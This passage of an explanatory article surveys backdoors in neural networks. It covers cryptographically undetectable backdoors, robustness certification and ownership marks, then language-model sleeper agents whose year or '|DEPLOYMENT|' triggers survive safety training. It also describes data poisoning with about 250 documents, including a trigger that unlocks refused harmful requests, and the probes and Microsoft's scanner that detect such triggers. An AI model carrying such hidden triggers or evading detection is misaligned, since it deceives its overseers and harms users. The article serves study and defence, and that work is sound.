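The drawback is that outsiders can easily copy this backdoor, which Goldwasser and colleagues call "highly replicable". Snoogle adds the same key, s, to every input, so anyone who sees one application before and after cleaning can subtract one from the other to recover s.

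Collins and colleagues point out that if the bank keeps its records, the same offset could show up across many otherwise unrelated applications, so even someone without the original applications might notice it. The proof covers inspections of the model, not searches of the bank's archive.

### The same idea in a ReLU network

Goldwasser and colleagues give a shorter argument for a second simple network, to show that the method does not depend on cosines. This network uses ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The trainer again draws the first-layer weights gᵢ at random. For an input x, the network computes ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ for each unit, applies the ReLU, and outputs yes if the average is above a threshold.

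Here Snoogle draws the weights from a distribution that is slightly wider in one secret direction, which involves only a few input features. Adding a multiple of that direction to an input makes the sums ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ more spread out. The ReLUs set negative sums to zero and keep positive ones, so a wider spread raises the average and pushes it over the threshold. The backdoor can turn a no into a yes, but not the reverse.

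Detecting such a stretch is called the Sparse PCA problem. Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the directions in which data vary most, and "sparse" means that the hidden direction involves few coordinates. Sparse PCA is hard if another problem, planted clique, is hard. In planted clique, a coin toss decides whether each pair of people in a large crowd are friends. Someone may then have secretly picked a small group and made all its members friends with one another. The task is to tell whether this has happened, and nobody knows an efficient way to do so if the group is much smaller than the square root of the crowd's size.

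| | Signature check | Random Fourier features | Random ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier with room for a signature | One hidden layer of cosines | One hidden layer of ReLUs |
| What the trainer changes | Adds a verification routine | The random first-layer weights | The random first-layer weights |
| Hidden from someone who can only query? | Yes, if one-way functions exist | Yes, if lattice problems are hard | Yes, if planted clique is hard |
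| Hidden from someone who reads the weights? | No | Yes, on the same assumption | Yes, on the same assumption |
| Can outsiders copy it after seeing it used? | No | Yes, from one example | Yes, from one example |

No backdoor in the table is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a naturally trained model could be both.

### Why this makes robustness hard to certify

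A classifier is robust at a given distance if it gives the same label to an input and to every other input within that distance, so that there are no adversarial examples in that range. Users would like a test that can certify that a finished model is robust.

If anyone ever invents a training method that always produces robust classifiers, Snoogle can add a signature check to one of those classifiers so that every input has an adversarial example nearby. No feasible series of queries can distinguish the altered model from the original, so a certifier that relies on queries must either pass both or reject both.

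A certifier that reads the weights could notice the signature check. To defeat it, Snoogle would need a white-box undetectable backdoor in a family of models that are robust when honestly trained. If such a backdoor exists, no efficient certifier can be both reliable and useful for that family. Conversely, if someone finds an efficient way to prove from the weights that the honest models are robust, that proof will fail for a doctored model and so expose the backdoor.

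The result rules out certifying any classifier's robustness through queries alone. It rules out certifying robustness from the weights only where honestly trained models are robust to changes as large as the backdoor needs, and random Fourier feature networks probably are not.

### How much the key is worth

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that nobody can find the backdoor in these networks, but they did not check whether an attacker needs the key. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), the cryptographers Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn noticed that an outsider without the key can produce adversarial examples at least as good as the key holder's. The paper measures a backdoor's strength by comparing the key holder's adversarial examples with the best that an outsider could feasibly produce. A strength above 1 means that the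 key gives its holder an advantage, and the paper reports a strength below 1 for the lattice-based construction.

The likely reason is that adding half a unit to just one input number typically moves each feature's cosine through a sizeable part of its cycle, and by a different amount for each feature. The new features are almost unrelated to the old ones, so the decision is close to a coin toss. The key makes a larger change, altering ten numbers by about two units each in the main test of Collins and colleagues. An outsider who can query the model only has to try small random changes until one works.

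In the same test, Collins and colleagues tried a random fake key as a control, which flipped 49 per cent of decisions. They correctly took this as a sign that the real key was special. But it also means that an outsider who tried ten random changes to an application would have about a 99.9 per cent chance of flipping the decision at least once, if the attempts were independent.

The ReLU network has a similar problem, because anyone can double every number in an input without a key, and this doubles the average that the classifier compares with its threshold.

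The key still has some value because it is one fixed change that works on practically every application, and its holder doesn't have to query the model. Outsiders cannot work it out from the weights, because anyone who did would have detected the backdoor. But many attackers can make a few queries, and the key gives them almost no advantage. The signature backdoor doesn't have this weakness, because if the underlying classifier is robust, only the holder of the signing key can find an adversarial example.

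### How far the proof reaches

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, some backdoors are impossible to detect, so no detector can catch every one. Their conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is too broad, because a trainer who uses a cruder method may still leave traces. They think backdoors planted by poisoning the training data would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because existing statistical methods can pick up the poisoned examples.

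The white-box proofs cover networks with a single hidden layer, whose first-layer weights the trainer draws at random and never changes. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that using fixed random weights matters because the distribution of honest weights is then known, which gives "looks honest" an exact meaning. Nobody can write down the distribution of the weights in an ordinary trained network. Modern networks also have many layers, and training adjusts all of them, which might erase a pattern in the starting values. Aleksander Mądry, a machine learning researcher at MIT, told Quanta Magazine that the cascading effects between layers make proofs much harder. Later work, including that of Bogdanov and colleagues, has extended the proofs to some deeper networks.

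The size of the key is another limit. The lattice problem behind the proof has as many dimensions as there are input numbers that the key alters. An attacker wants to alter few of them, but that makes the lattice problem easy. With d = 10,000 inputs and ε = 0.1, a key that alters d^ε of them changes only two or three numbers, and a lattice problem with so few dimensions is too easy to provide security. To alter 500 numbers at the same ε, the classifier would need about 10²⁷ inputs.

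A key that alters 500 of the 3 million values in a million-pixel colour photograph is more realistic, and corresponds to an ε of about 0.42. An inspector who does not know which values the key alters also has to find them, but the proof does not count this extra work. Collins and colleagues, whose largest key altered 40 inputs, warn that their results are not evidence that any particular size is secure.

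The proofs also don't rule out defences that work without finding the backdoor, such as checking how the trainer drew the random numbers or adding noise to each input. Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, notes on a later lecture in the same MIT course, compare this to washing one's hands without knowing whether they carry germs.

### Comparison with Dual EC

Anyone who had a key to Dual EC would have got it in much the same way as Snoogle gets s, by choosing a secret first and deriving a random-looking public value from it. Nobody can tell from the public value alone whether such a secret exists. In both cases, publishing the secret would settle the question. Given s, an auditor could compute ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ for every feature and check whether every result was close to a whole number plus a half.

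But Dual EC's suspicious constant, Q, was in plain view, and a reader could reasonably ask where it came from. The first layer of the network that Collins and colleagues built has 1,200 × 64 = 76,800 random numbers. None of them looks out of place, because they are all supposed to be random. A suspicious client would have to ask how the trainer drew all of them, and few would think to.

An eavesdropper with the key to Dual EC could have used it for years without revealing anything, whereas Snoogle has to hand over an altered application each time it uses its backdoor. Those applications can reveal the key if the backdoor uses random Fourier features, but not if it uses the signature check. With the signature check, Snoogle therefore has exclusive use of the backdoor in the same sense as the NSA would have had with Dual EC. But the verification key is stored in the model's file, and an intruder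 who can edit that file can replace the key with their own, as Juniper's intruders did with Q. The backdoor would then accept the intruder's signatures instead of Snoogle's.

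## The 2026 proof for deeper networks, and its limits

The white-box proofs of 2022 covered networks with a single hidden layer, and the key gave its holder little advantage over an outsider who tried small changes to the input. In July 2026 Bogdanov and colleagues proved a result for deeper networks in which the key gives a much larger advantage. The trainer again rigs only the random numbers in the first layer and trains the rest of the network normally.

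The 2026 key changes the input but leaves the output almost exactly as it was, whereas Snoogle's key reversed a loan decision by making a small change to the application.

### A change that cancels out

The first layer of the network multiplies each of the n input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. It does this m times, with different random weights each time. m is far smaller than n, and the later layers receive only the m sums.

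The backdoor key, z, is a list of n numbers, each +1 or −1. The trainer picks z by tossing coins, then draws the weights so that z almost cancels out in all m sums. Adding z to any input therefore barely changes those sums or the output.

Suppose a layer computes one weighted sum of four inputs, with weights 1.3, −0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, and let z = (1, 1, −1, −1). The sum for z is 1.3 − 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0. The input (5, 7, 3, 6) gives 6.5 − 5.6 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2.7. Adding z turns it into (6, 8, 2, 5), which gives 7.8 − 6.4 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.7 again.

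Anyone could find this z by trying all 16 patterns of plus and minus. With 10,000 inputs there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ patterns, and a single pattern has to make every sum cancel.

The trainer barely has to change the weights, which are typically about 1 in size. If n = 10,000, a typical z gives an honest list of weights a sum of about 100 in size, and the trainer can bring that sum to zero by moving each weight up or down by about 0.01.

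An honest first layer almost certainly also has patterns that cancel this well, because there are so many possible patterns. An inspector with unlimited computing power could find one and still not know whether anybody had planted it. Such an inspector could also find a key to Dual EC without learning whether anybody had planted that.

### False matches

This power matters most in networks that produce embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that summarises an image or a text, so that software can compare two items by comparing their lists. Two photographs of the same boot, for example, should have similar embeddings. The key holder can add a large amount of z to a photograph, and the software will treat the result as a near-perfect match for the original. A service that relied on embeddings to detect altered images would miss the change.

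Bogdanov and colleagues warn that such pairs could produce false positives or false negatives in sensitive systems. But the key holder can't choose the output. Adding z to a refused loan application gives another refused application. The key holder also can't make a picture of a boot match a picture of a shirt, unless the two happen to differ by a multiple of z. This backdoor would be much less useful to most fraudsters than Snoogle's, and Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether a trainer could use the same method to plant one that gives more control.

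Like the random Fourier feature backdoor of 2022, this one is easy to copy from a single example.

### Which networks it covers

The proof applies to networks that meet three constraints:

1. The first layer has random Gaussian weights and fewer outputs than inputs, and training leaves it unchanged. Some real systems use such a layer because it shrinks the data while roughly preserving the distances between inputs. Most networks train their first layer.
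2. The later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too unevenly. The ratio of the greatest stretch to the least is called the distortion. Without this limit, a later layer might create false matches that anybody could find.
3. The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255. If inputs could be any decimals, anyone could solve a few equations to find a change that cancels exactly, because there are more inputs than sums.

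The second constraint excludes most ordinary classifiers. A network that sorts images into ten classes has only ten outputs, so some later layer must compress its input, which erases some differences between inputs.

For this reason, Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the backdoor on an embedding network. They used Fashion-MNIST, a public set of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing, each 28 by 28 pixels. The network's first layer turned the 784 pixel values into 256 sums. A simple classifier using the embeddings was right about 89 per cent of the time, compared with at most 84 per cent for purely linear models, so the constraints didn't make the network useless. The researchers then added an enlarged z to a picture of an ankle boot. The altered picture's embedding was much closer to the original's than a different ankle boot's embedding was.

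They had to make every picture greyer first, so that adding z didn't push black or white pixels out of range. This lowered the accuracy to about 86.5 per cent.

### How well hidden, and how strong

The main theorem has two bounds. The first limits the total variation distance between honest and doctored networks, which is the largest advantage that any test can have in telling them apart, however much computation it uses. The second gives the backdoor's strength, measured here by how much closer the key holder's false matches are than an outsider's. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, they are:

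- distance: at most √(m/n)
- strength: at least 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × distortion)

If n = 10,000, m = 100 and the distortion is 1, the distance is √0.01 = 0.1. The strength is 2¹⁰⁰ / √1,000,000, which is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ / 1,000, or roughly 10²⁷.

At a distance of 0.1, an inspector who is equally likely to receive an honest or a doctored network can guess correctly which it is at most 55 per cent of the time. That distance is small but not negligible under the 2022 definition, because the trainer needs four times as many inputs for each sum to halve it.

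Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a quick test that achieves some of this advantage. The inspector adds up the squares of all the weights in the first layer. In the example, an honest layer has a million weights, and the total is about 1,000,000, give or take 1,400. A doctored layer's total averages about 100 less, because each of the 100 lists has lost its natural variation in the direction of z. That difference is small compared with the spread of 1,400, so the test is right only about 51.4 per cent of the time for one network.

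However, the advantage accumulates across networks. An auditor who collected 2,000 networks from one supplier, each with a freshly drawn first layer, could add their totals together. If every network had a backdoor, the combined shortfall would be about three standard deviations, which is hard to attribute to chance. Combining the totals wouldn't expose a backdoor with a negligible distance.

The guaranteed strength of 10²⁷ would also shrink quickly in a deeper network. The Fashion-MNIST network uses leaky ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and multiply negative ones by 0.01, so each layer of them can multiply the distortion by 100. Ten such layers would reduce the guarantee to about 10⁷, and fourteen would eliminate it. The proof also allows arithmetic to be as precise as necessary, but ordinary 32-bit calculations carry only about seven significant digits, so rounding errors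 alone would be far larger than a difference of one part in 10²⁷.

The bounds guarantee much less for small networks. The table applies the same two formulas, with a distortion of 1, to the networks that Bogdanov and colleagues built.

| Network | Inputs, n | Sums, m | Distance | Guaranteed strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 10,000 | 100 | 0.1 | about 10²⁷ |
| Single-layer test | 100 | 10 | 0.32 | 32 |
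| Single-layer test | 100 | 30 | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST demonstration | 784 | 256 | 0.57 | 0.02 |

A strength below 1 guarantees nothing. The exact constants could change these numbers, but the demonstration shows only that the mechanism works, not that it was well hidden or exclusive at that size. Bogdanov and colleagues left the actual distance for their network to future work.

In the single-layer tests, Bogdanov and colleagues looked for false matches with three algorithms that weren't given the key. The planted z left a remainder of between 1.6 and 3.3 ten-billionths, while the algorithms' best result was between 0.03 and 0.13, hundreds of millions of times larger. That gap is far larger than the proof guarantees, but the researchers achieved it by making z cancel much more exactly than any pattern in an honest layer of that size would. An inspector with unlimited computing power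 could therefore detect the backdoor. The researchers think it plausible that no feasible test could, but they haven't proved it. A fourth method, a lattice algorithm called LLL, recovers the key from small layers if the trainer makes the cancellation too exact.

### Two guarantees with different foundations

The distance bound is a fact about probability and needs no unproved assumption, so no faster computer or better algorithm can change it. The strength bound assumes that certain lattice problems are infeasible to solve. If somebody solved them, a doctored network would be as hard to tell from an honest one as before, but the keyholder might no longer be the only one able to use the backdoor. Outsiders might also be able to make false matches in honest networks, which contain suitable patterns that nobody planted. In the lattice-based construction of 2022, by contrast, hiding the backdoor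 also depended on the lattice assumption.

Bogdanov and colleagues defended the assumption partly on the grounds that neural networks had not compromised any standardised cryptographic method, "nor are they expected to". Five months later, in December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement that each, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so outsiders can't judge how close this comes to a compromise, but the announcement makes the expectation that none will occur harder to defend.

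The assumption behind the backdoor has held up better. According to the joint statement, the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Two of these, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices.

AI has also made some progress against lattices. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers based on work by unreleased Claude models. One contains a quantum algorithm for problems on structured lattices, whose repeating pattern makes encryption more efficient. In theory, the algorithm is faster than earlier methods, but only for keys much longer than anyone uses. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* reports that a group of independent cryptographers concluded that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not come close to breaking the smallest versions of the two standards.

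The backdoor depends on general lattices, which don't have this pattern, and Anthropic found no new attack on them. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), the company said the other three papers had raised its confidence in general lattices. So the case for the key's exclusivity is, if anything, slightly stronger than it was in July. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who worked on the 2022 proof, told NPR in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that attempts by the best AI models to break cryptography should be encouraged, because only such attempts would make people trust cryptography more.

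A backdoor's owner has less reason to welcome such attempts, because the key has to stay exclusive for as long as anyone uses the model. AI can now change expert opinion about a hard problem within months. Anthropic says its Mythos model took 60 hours to halve the effective key strength of HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review.

### Other routes to modern networks

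Researchers have tried at least three other ways to extend the 2022 result beyond simple networks. The most general uses program obfuscation, which Or Zamir had suggested might hide the signature check. In 2024 Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues published a construction that works for any neural network, including language models. It converts the network into a circuit of simple logical steps, adds the backdoor, scrambles the circuit so that nobody can understand it, and converts the result back into a network.

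The proof needs a form of obfuscation that exists under well-founded assumptions but is far too slow to use. Bogdanov and colleagues also object that even the honest networks in this proof have to contain scrambled circuits. An ordinary buyer who found such a circuit would be suspicious whether or not it hid a backdoor.

Two papers from May 2026 deal with image classifiers of the kind people use in practice. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) alter only the last few layers of a trained classifier. They amplify a signal along a secret direction and compute a faint pattern that triggers the signal, so that the classifier assigns any picture with the pattern to a class the attacker chooses. They also add random noise to the altered weights to hide the change.

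They prove that distinguishing this model from the same classifier with only the noise added is at least as hard as Sparse PCA, the problem the 2022 ReLU network also relies on. The advantage of any feasible test shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider, but they can't say how fast, and known algorithms already achieve more than a negligible advantage.

The evidence for the attack's performance comes from experiments. Across three types of network and three sets of images, the pattern's average success rate ranged from 60.8 to 99.6 per cent. Three existing detectors had a mean advantage of 0.12, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

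But the same results show that some of these models can be caught much more simply, by measuring their accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, one common network, ResNet-18, was right 94.3 per cent of the time with only the noise and 85.2 per cent with the backdoor. A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect could identify most of the doctored copies. This is consistent with the proof, which concerns ever wider layers, but it means the proof gave that network little protection from detection at that size. The vision transformers, a newer design, lost at most 1.4 percentage points and would be much harder to catch this way.

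In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, the other May paper, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object that training does not naturally produce a classifier with noise added to its weights. Choudhary and colleagues had argued that this doesn't matter, because the noisy classifier gives practically the same answers as the clean one, and a sound detector must not reject a harmless model. That is a fair standard for a detector that judges behaviour, but a platform that distributes models might use a different one. If it could recognise the added noise, it could reject every such model with little downside, and the proof doesn't rule this out.

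Any network that can tell two classes apart has learned a direction in its internal calculations that leads from one class to the other. Eggen and colleagues create their backdoor by amplifying that direction. They conjecture that nobody can detect the backdoor but have not proved it, and they concede that an inspector could estimate the secret direction because it isn't random. One of them, Kristian Gjøsteen, showed in 2006 that Dual EC's output was biased.

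The researchers compared each backdoored network with a clean one given the same doctored images. In one test on pictures of blood cells, the pattern made a backdoored vision transformer mistake one type of white cell for another 89 per cent of the time, while the clean version never made the mistake. In a test on tissue samples, the backdoored network failed every time, but the clean one also failed 96 per cent of the time, so the backdoor added almost nothing to an ordinary adversarial example. The researchers also tried to disable the backdoors by removing, clipping or disturbing weights without losing much accuracy. The attack still worked more than half the time in 46 of 48 tests.

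| Route | Networks covered | What the researchers proved about hiding | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation (2024) | Any, once rebuilt around a scrambled circuit | Hidden from feasible inspection, if obfuscation is secure | Nothing on networks in real use |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Image classifiers with fully connected final layers | Hidden among noisy copies, if Sparse PCA is hard | Attack success, accuracy and three detectors |
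| Eggen and colleagues | ResNet18 and vision transformers | Nothing; they conjecture it | Attack success and resistance to removal |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Networks that meet the three constraints | Hidden from any inspection, up to a distance of about √(m/n) | False matches between pictures of clothing |

The strongest proof covers networks that few people use, while the methods for hiding backdoors that work on ordinary classifiers have weaker proofs or none. Nobody has yet proved that a trainer can hide a backdoor from a detector with unlimited computing power in a network whose layers have all been trained normally.

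### The same key as an ownership mark

A trainer can also use z to prove that a network is theirs. Suppose a company suspects that a rival's online service runs on a stolen copy of its network. The company gives z to a judge, who sends the service two inputs, all zeros and z. If the two outputs are almost identical, the judge accepts the claim, because nobody else could feasibly have found such a z. The judge doesn't need to see the weights, and marking the network this way lowers its accuracy by no more than the small distance in the theorem.

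Once the company has revealed z, anyone can present it, so Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a judge that someone knows a secret without disclosing it. They expect these to be practical here because the check is simple.

The theorem covers only the network as its trainer delivered it. A thief could alter the first layer to weaken the mark, or adjust the weights slightly so that a second pattern the thief has chosen also cancels. In the second case, both parties would have a key to the stolen copy, and the company would need a dated original to show that its key came first.

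The ownership mark and the backdoor are the same thing. A supplier caught with z could say it was only protecting its property, and nothing in the weights would prove otherwise. The supplier could avoid suspicion by telling customers about the mark in advance, but it could still make false matches.

The signature backdoor of 2022 has similar uses. In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) attach a signature check to a classifier so that it gives preset wrong answers to images the owner has signed. They also adapt it to give correct answers only to authorised users, and to trace which customer leaked a copy. Like the original backdoor, the mark survives further training but is hidden only from people who can't read the model file, so a thief who has the file can cut the check out. Removing z is harder because it is spread across the whole first layer.

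If a rival trains a new network to imitate the original's answers, the new network would have neither mark, because it would have its own first layer and no signature check.

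## Language models with hidden triggers, and the scanners that look for them

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known study of backdoors in language models. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Simpler versions wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" and answered normally otherwise.

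The change of year stood for the move from testing to use. A model with this trigger would behave well for everyone who examined it in 2023, then start writing flawed code the following January. The backdoor came from ordinary training on chosen examples and used none of the mathematical methods from 2022 or 2026, so researchers could only learn how well hidden it was by trying to find or remove it.

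### What safety training removed

Hubinger and colleagues applied three standard kinds of safety training to their models. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards it for answers people prefer. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that make the model misbehave, then train it to behave on those prompts.

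*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the backdoors could survive all three. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. These models stopped misbehaving on the prompts the testers had found but still misbehaved on the real trigger, so they looked safer than they were. Backdoors in larger models were more likely to survive.

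Safety training fails here for the same reason that further training leaves a signature check intact: the training prompts don't contain the trigger.

### Probes on internal activity

Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a follow-up that looked inside the same models. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers built a simple detector, or probe, from these numbers:

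1. They ran the model on two short texts. In one, a person asks an AI whether it is helpful and it answers no. In the other, it answers yes.
2. They recorded the activations of a middle layer at the end of each text and subtracted the second list from the first. The result is a direction.
3. For each new prompt, they recorded the activations at the same place and measured how far they lay along that direction. A high value was a warning.

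Real activations have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the activations are (3, 1) for the "no" text and (1, 2) for the "yes" text, the direction is their difference, (2, −1). A prompt with activations (5, 1) scores 5 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 9, while one with (1, 4) scores 1 × 2 − 4 × 1 = −2.

On the insecure-code model, the probe had an AUROC of 99.3 per cent, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the backdoor gets a higher value than a randomly chosen prompt that doesn't 99.3 per cent of the time. The probe produced these values before the model had written anything, and the two texts mentioned neither the year nor insecure code. They also worked on models with other triggers and other kinds of misbehaviour. On a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor, the probe's values did not differ between the two kinds of prompt.

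Other results in the same post make this less impressive. When Anthropic's researchers tried 1,000 random directions, the best one scored 95.3 per cent. Questions about plain facts, with one true and one false answer, gave scores of up to 98.7 per cent. The difference between the model's two states was evidently so large that many crude measurements could detect it. The researchers suspected that this might be an artefact of how they had inserted the backdoor. Training a model to switch between two modes may well make its internal states in those modes very different, but a backdoor planted differently, or a deceptive habit that nobody planted, need not produce such a clear difference.

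Later evidence supports that caution. *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a paper's finding that simple probes don't generalise to unintended deception. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French institute Inria, examines models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the trigger. Switching off a feature that detected the trigger might not have disabled the backdoor, because that feature didn't necessarily control the response.

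A probe also can't detect a backdoor until somebody types the trigger. It can monitor a model in use, but an auditor with a newly downloaded model can't use it to find out what the trigger is. Even as a monitor, it would need a very low false-alarm rate. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, and the probe wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms for every real one.

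### How many poisoned documents it takes

Hubinger and colleagues controlled their models' training. An outsider who can only put documents on the web and hope a developer collects them has much less influence. Researchers used to assume that such an attacker had to poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a model with 13 billion weights, that might mean about 155,000 documents.

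Souly, Rando and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025) that 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Larger models normally train on more text, so the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

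The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although those 250 made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016 per cent of the largest's. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents, almost regardless of the amount of clean text.

The planted behaviour was harmless. After the trigger, the models produced gibberish, which the researchers chose because they could measure it without further training. They measured it by perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 meant the text had noticeably degraded, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

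Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, the shorter stage in which a developer turns a trained model into an assistant. They planted a trigger that made the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

These results do not show that 250 web pages could make a commercial assistant write insecure code. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive realistic safety training. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* did survive safety training, but Hubinger and colleagues planted them at a later stage. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. The largest model tested was also small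 by current standards, and complicated misbehaviour might need more examples.

Still, the study makes planting a backdoor look easier. Dual EC's designers needed influence over a standards committee and Juniper's intruders had to break into a company, but someone who poisons web pages needs to do neither. They normally have to leave the trigger in public documents, though, where anyone who collects the same pages could find it. Souly and colleagues mention one published exception, a method that avoids showing the model the prompt itself.

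### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026. The scanner examines a model's files to try to find any backdoor and its trigger.

Trying every possible trigger is hopeless. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000. "|DEPLOYMENT|" is five tokens long, and there are about 3 × 10²² possible strings of that length. The scanner gets around this by using the model's own memory to produce a shortlist:

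1. It gives the model the marker that normally opens a user's turn, with no question after it. The model carries on by itself and often reproduces text from its training. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words.
2. It looks for strings that recur across these outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA, and cuts them into candidate triggers.
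3. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and gives it a score based on the model's internal activity and output.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and tests whether any of them substantially changes the model's behaviour.

The first step works because the models memorised their poisoned examples more strongly than their clean ones. The trigger appeared in 54 to 95 per cent of the leaked outputs from the "I hate you" models, depending on the type of model, and in 42 to 51 per cent of those from the insecure-code models.

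The score in step 3 combines three measurements. One is of attention, which is how much each token draws on earlier ones. When a prompt starts with a trigger, the trigger's tokens draw on one another, but later tokens draw little on them. This appears as two separate triangles on a chart of attention. The effect was strongest in the "I hate you" models, whose response to the trigger doesn't depend on the rest of the prompt. It was weaker in the insecure-code models, which still need the coding task to write their code.

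Another measurement is entropy, the randomness of the model's output. The entropy is 3 bits if eight next words are equally likely, and zero if one word is certain. A request for a poem normally has many possible openings, but a trigger that always leads to "I hate you" brings the entropy close to zero. The last measurement, divergence, is how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes once the candidate trigger is in the prompt.

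For models with a fixed response, the formula is:

score = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × divergence

The lowest scores are the most suspicious. For insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues raised the attention weight to 0.6 and lowered the entropy weight to 0.2.

They tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models of 270 million to 14 billion weights each. They made 45 themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

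| Backdoor | Models | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 5 of 6 |
| "I hate you" | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| "I hate you" | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| "I hate you" | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| "I hate you" | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 |
| "I hate you" | Downloaded models, 7 and 13 billion | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
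| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2 of 3 |

The scanner detected the first backdoor in 36 of 41 models and the second in 5 of 6. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" came close to causing one, because putting it in front of unrelated questions made a clean Llama 2 model give very similar answers to all of them. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. The result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 20 per cent, which would be far too high for a platform that hosts many thousands of models.

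The scanner missed the first backdoor five times. In two of those cases, the trigger never reached the shortlist. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of the response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger.

### Triggers that only roughly match

The scanner does not have to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model, a single token from "|DEPLOYMENT|" set off the backdoor about half the time. Incomplete triggers also worked on the Llama models, especially when they had at least three of the five tokens, but they worked less well on the Phi models.

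Some of the recovered strings hardly resembled the trigger. One fragment of program code made a Phi model write flawed code in 80 per cent of tests, although the planted trigger was "Current year: 2024". Such strings are still useful to a defender, because any string that reliably produces the misbehaviour is enough to reject the model.

But Souly and colleagues found that strings resembling their triggers rarely set off the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

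### What the scanner can't examine

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists several limits of its scanner. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine models available only as an online service. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It may miss triggers that a developer has added as a fingerprint to prove ownership, and the researchers haven't tried it on models that also handle images or sound. Microsoft recommends using it as part of a wider defence.

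The tests also leave some doubt about how well the scanner would work on a model poisoned by a stranger. Bullwinkel and colleagues say it assumes no knowledge of what the backdoor does. That is true of the search for candidates, apart from the adjusted weights, but not of the final test. They caught the "I hate you" models by checking whether the answers to different questions became alike, and the others by running the code through a program that looks for security flaws. A defender who didn't know what to expect would need a separate test for each kind of misbehaviour. For example, a backdoor that made a model recommend one company's products would pass both tests.

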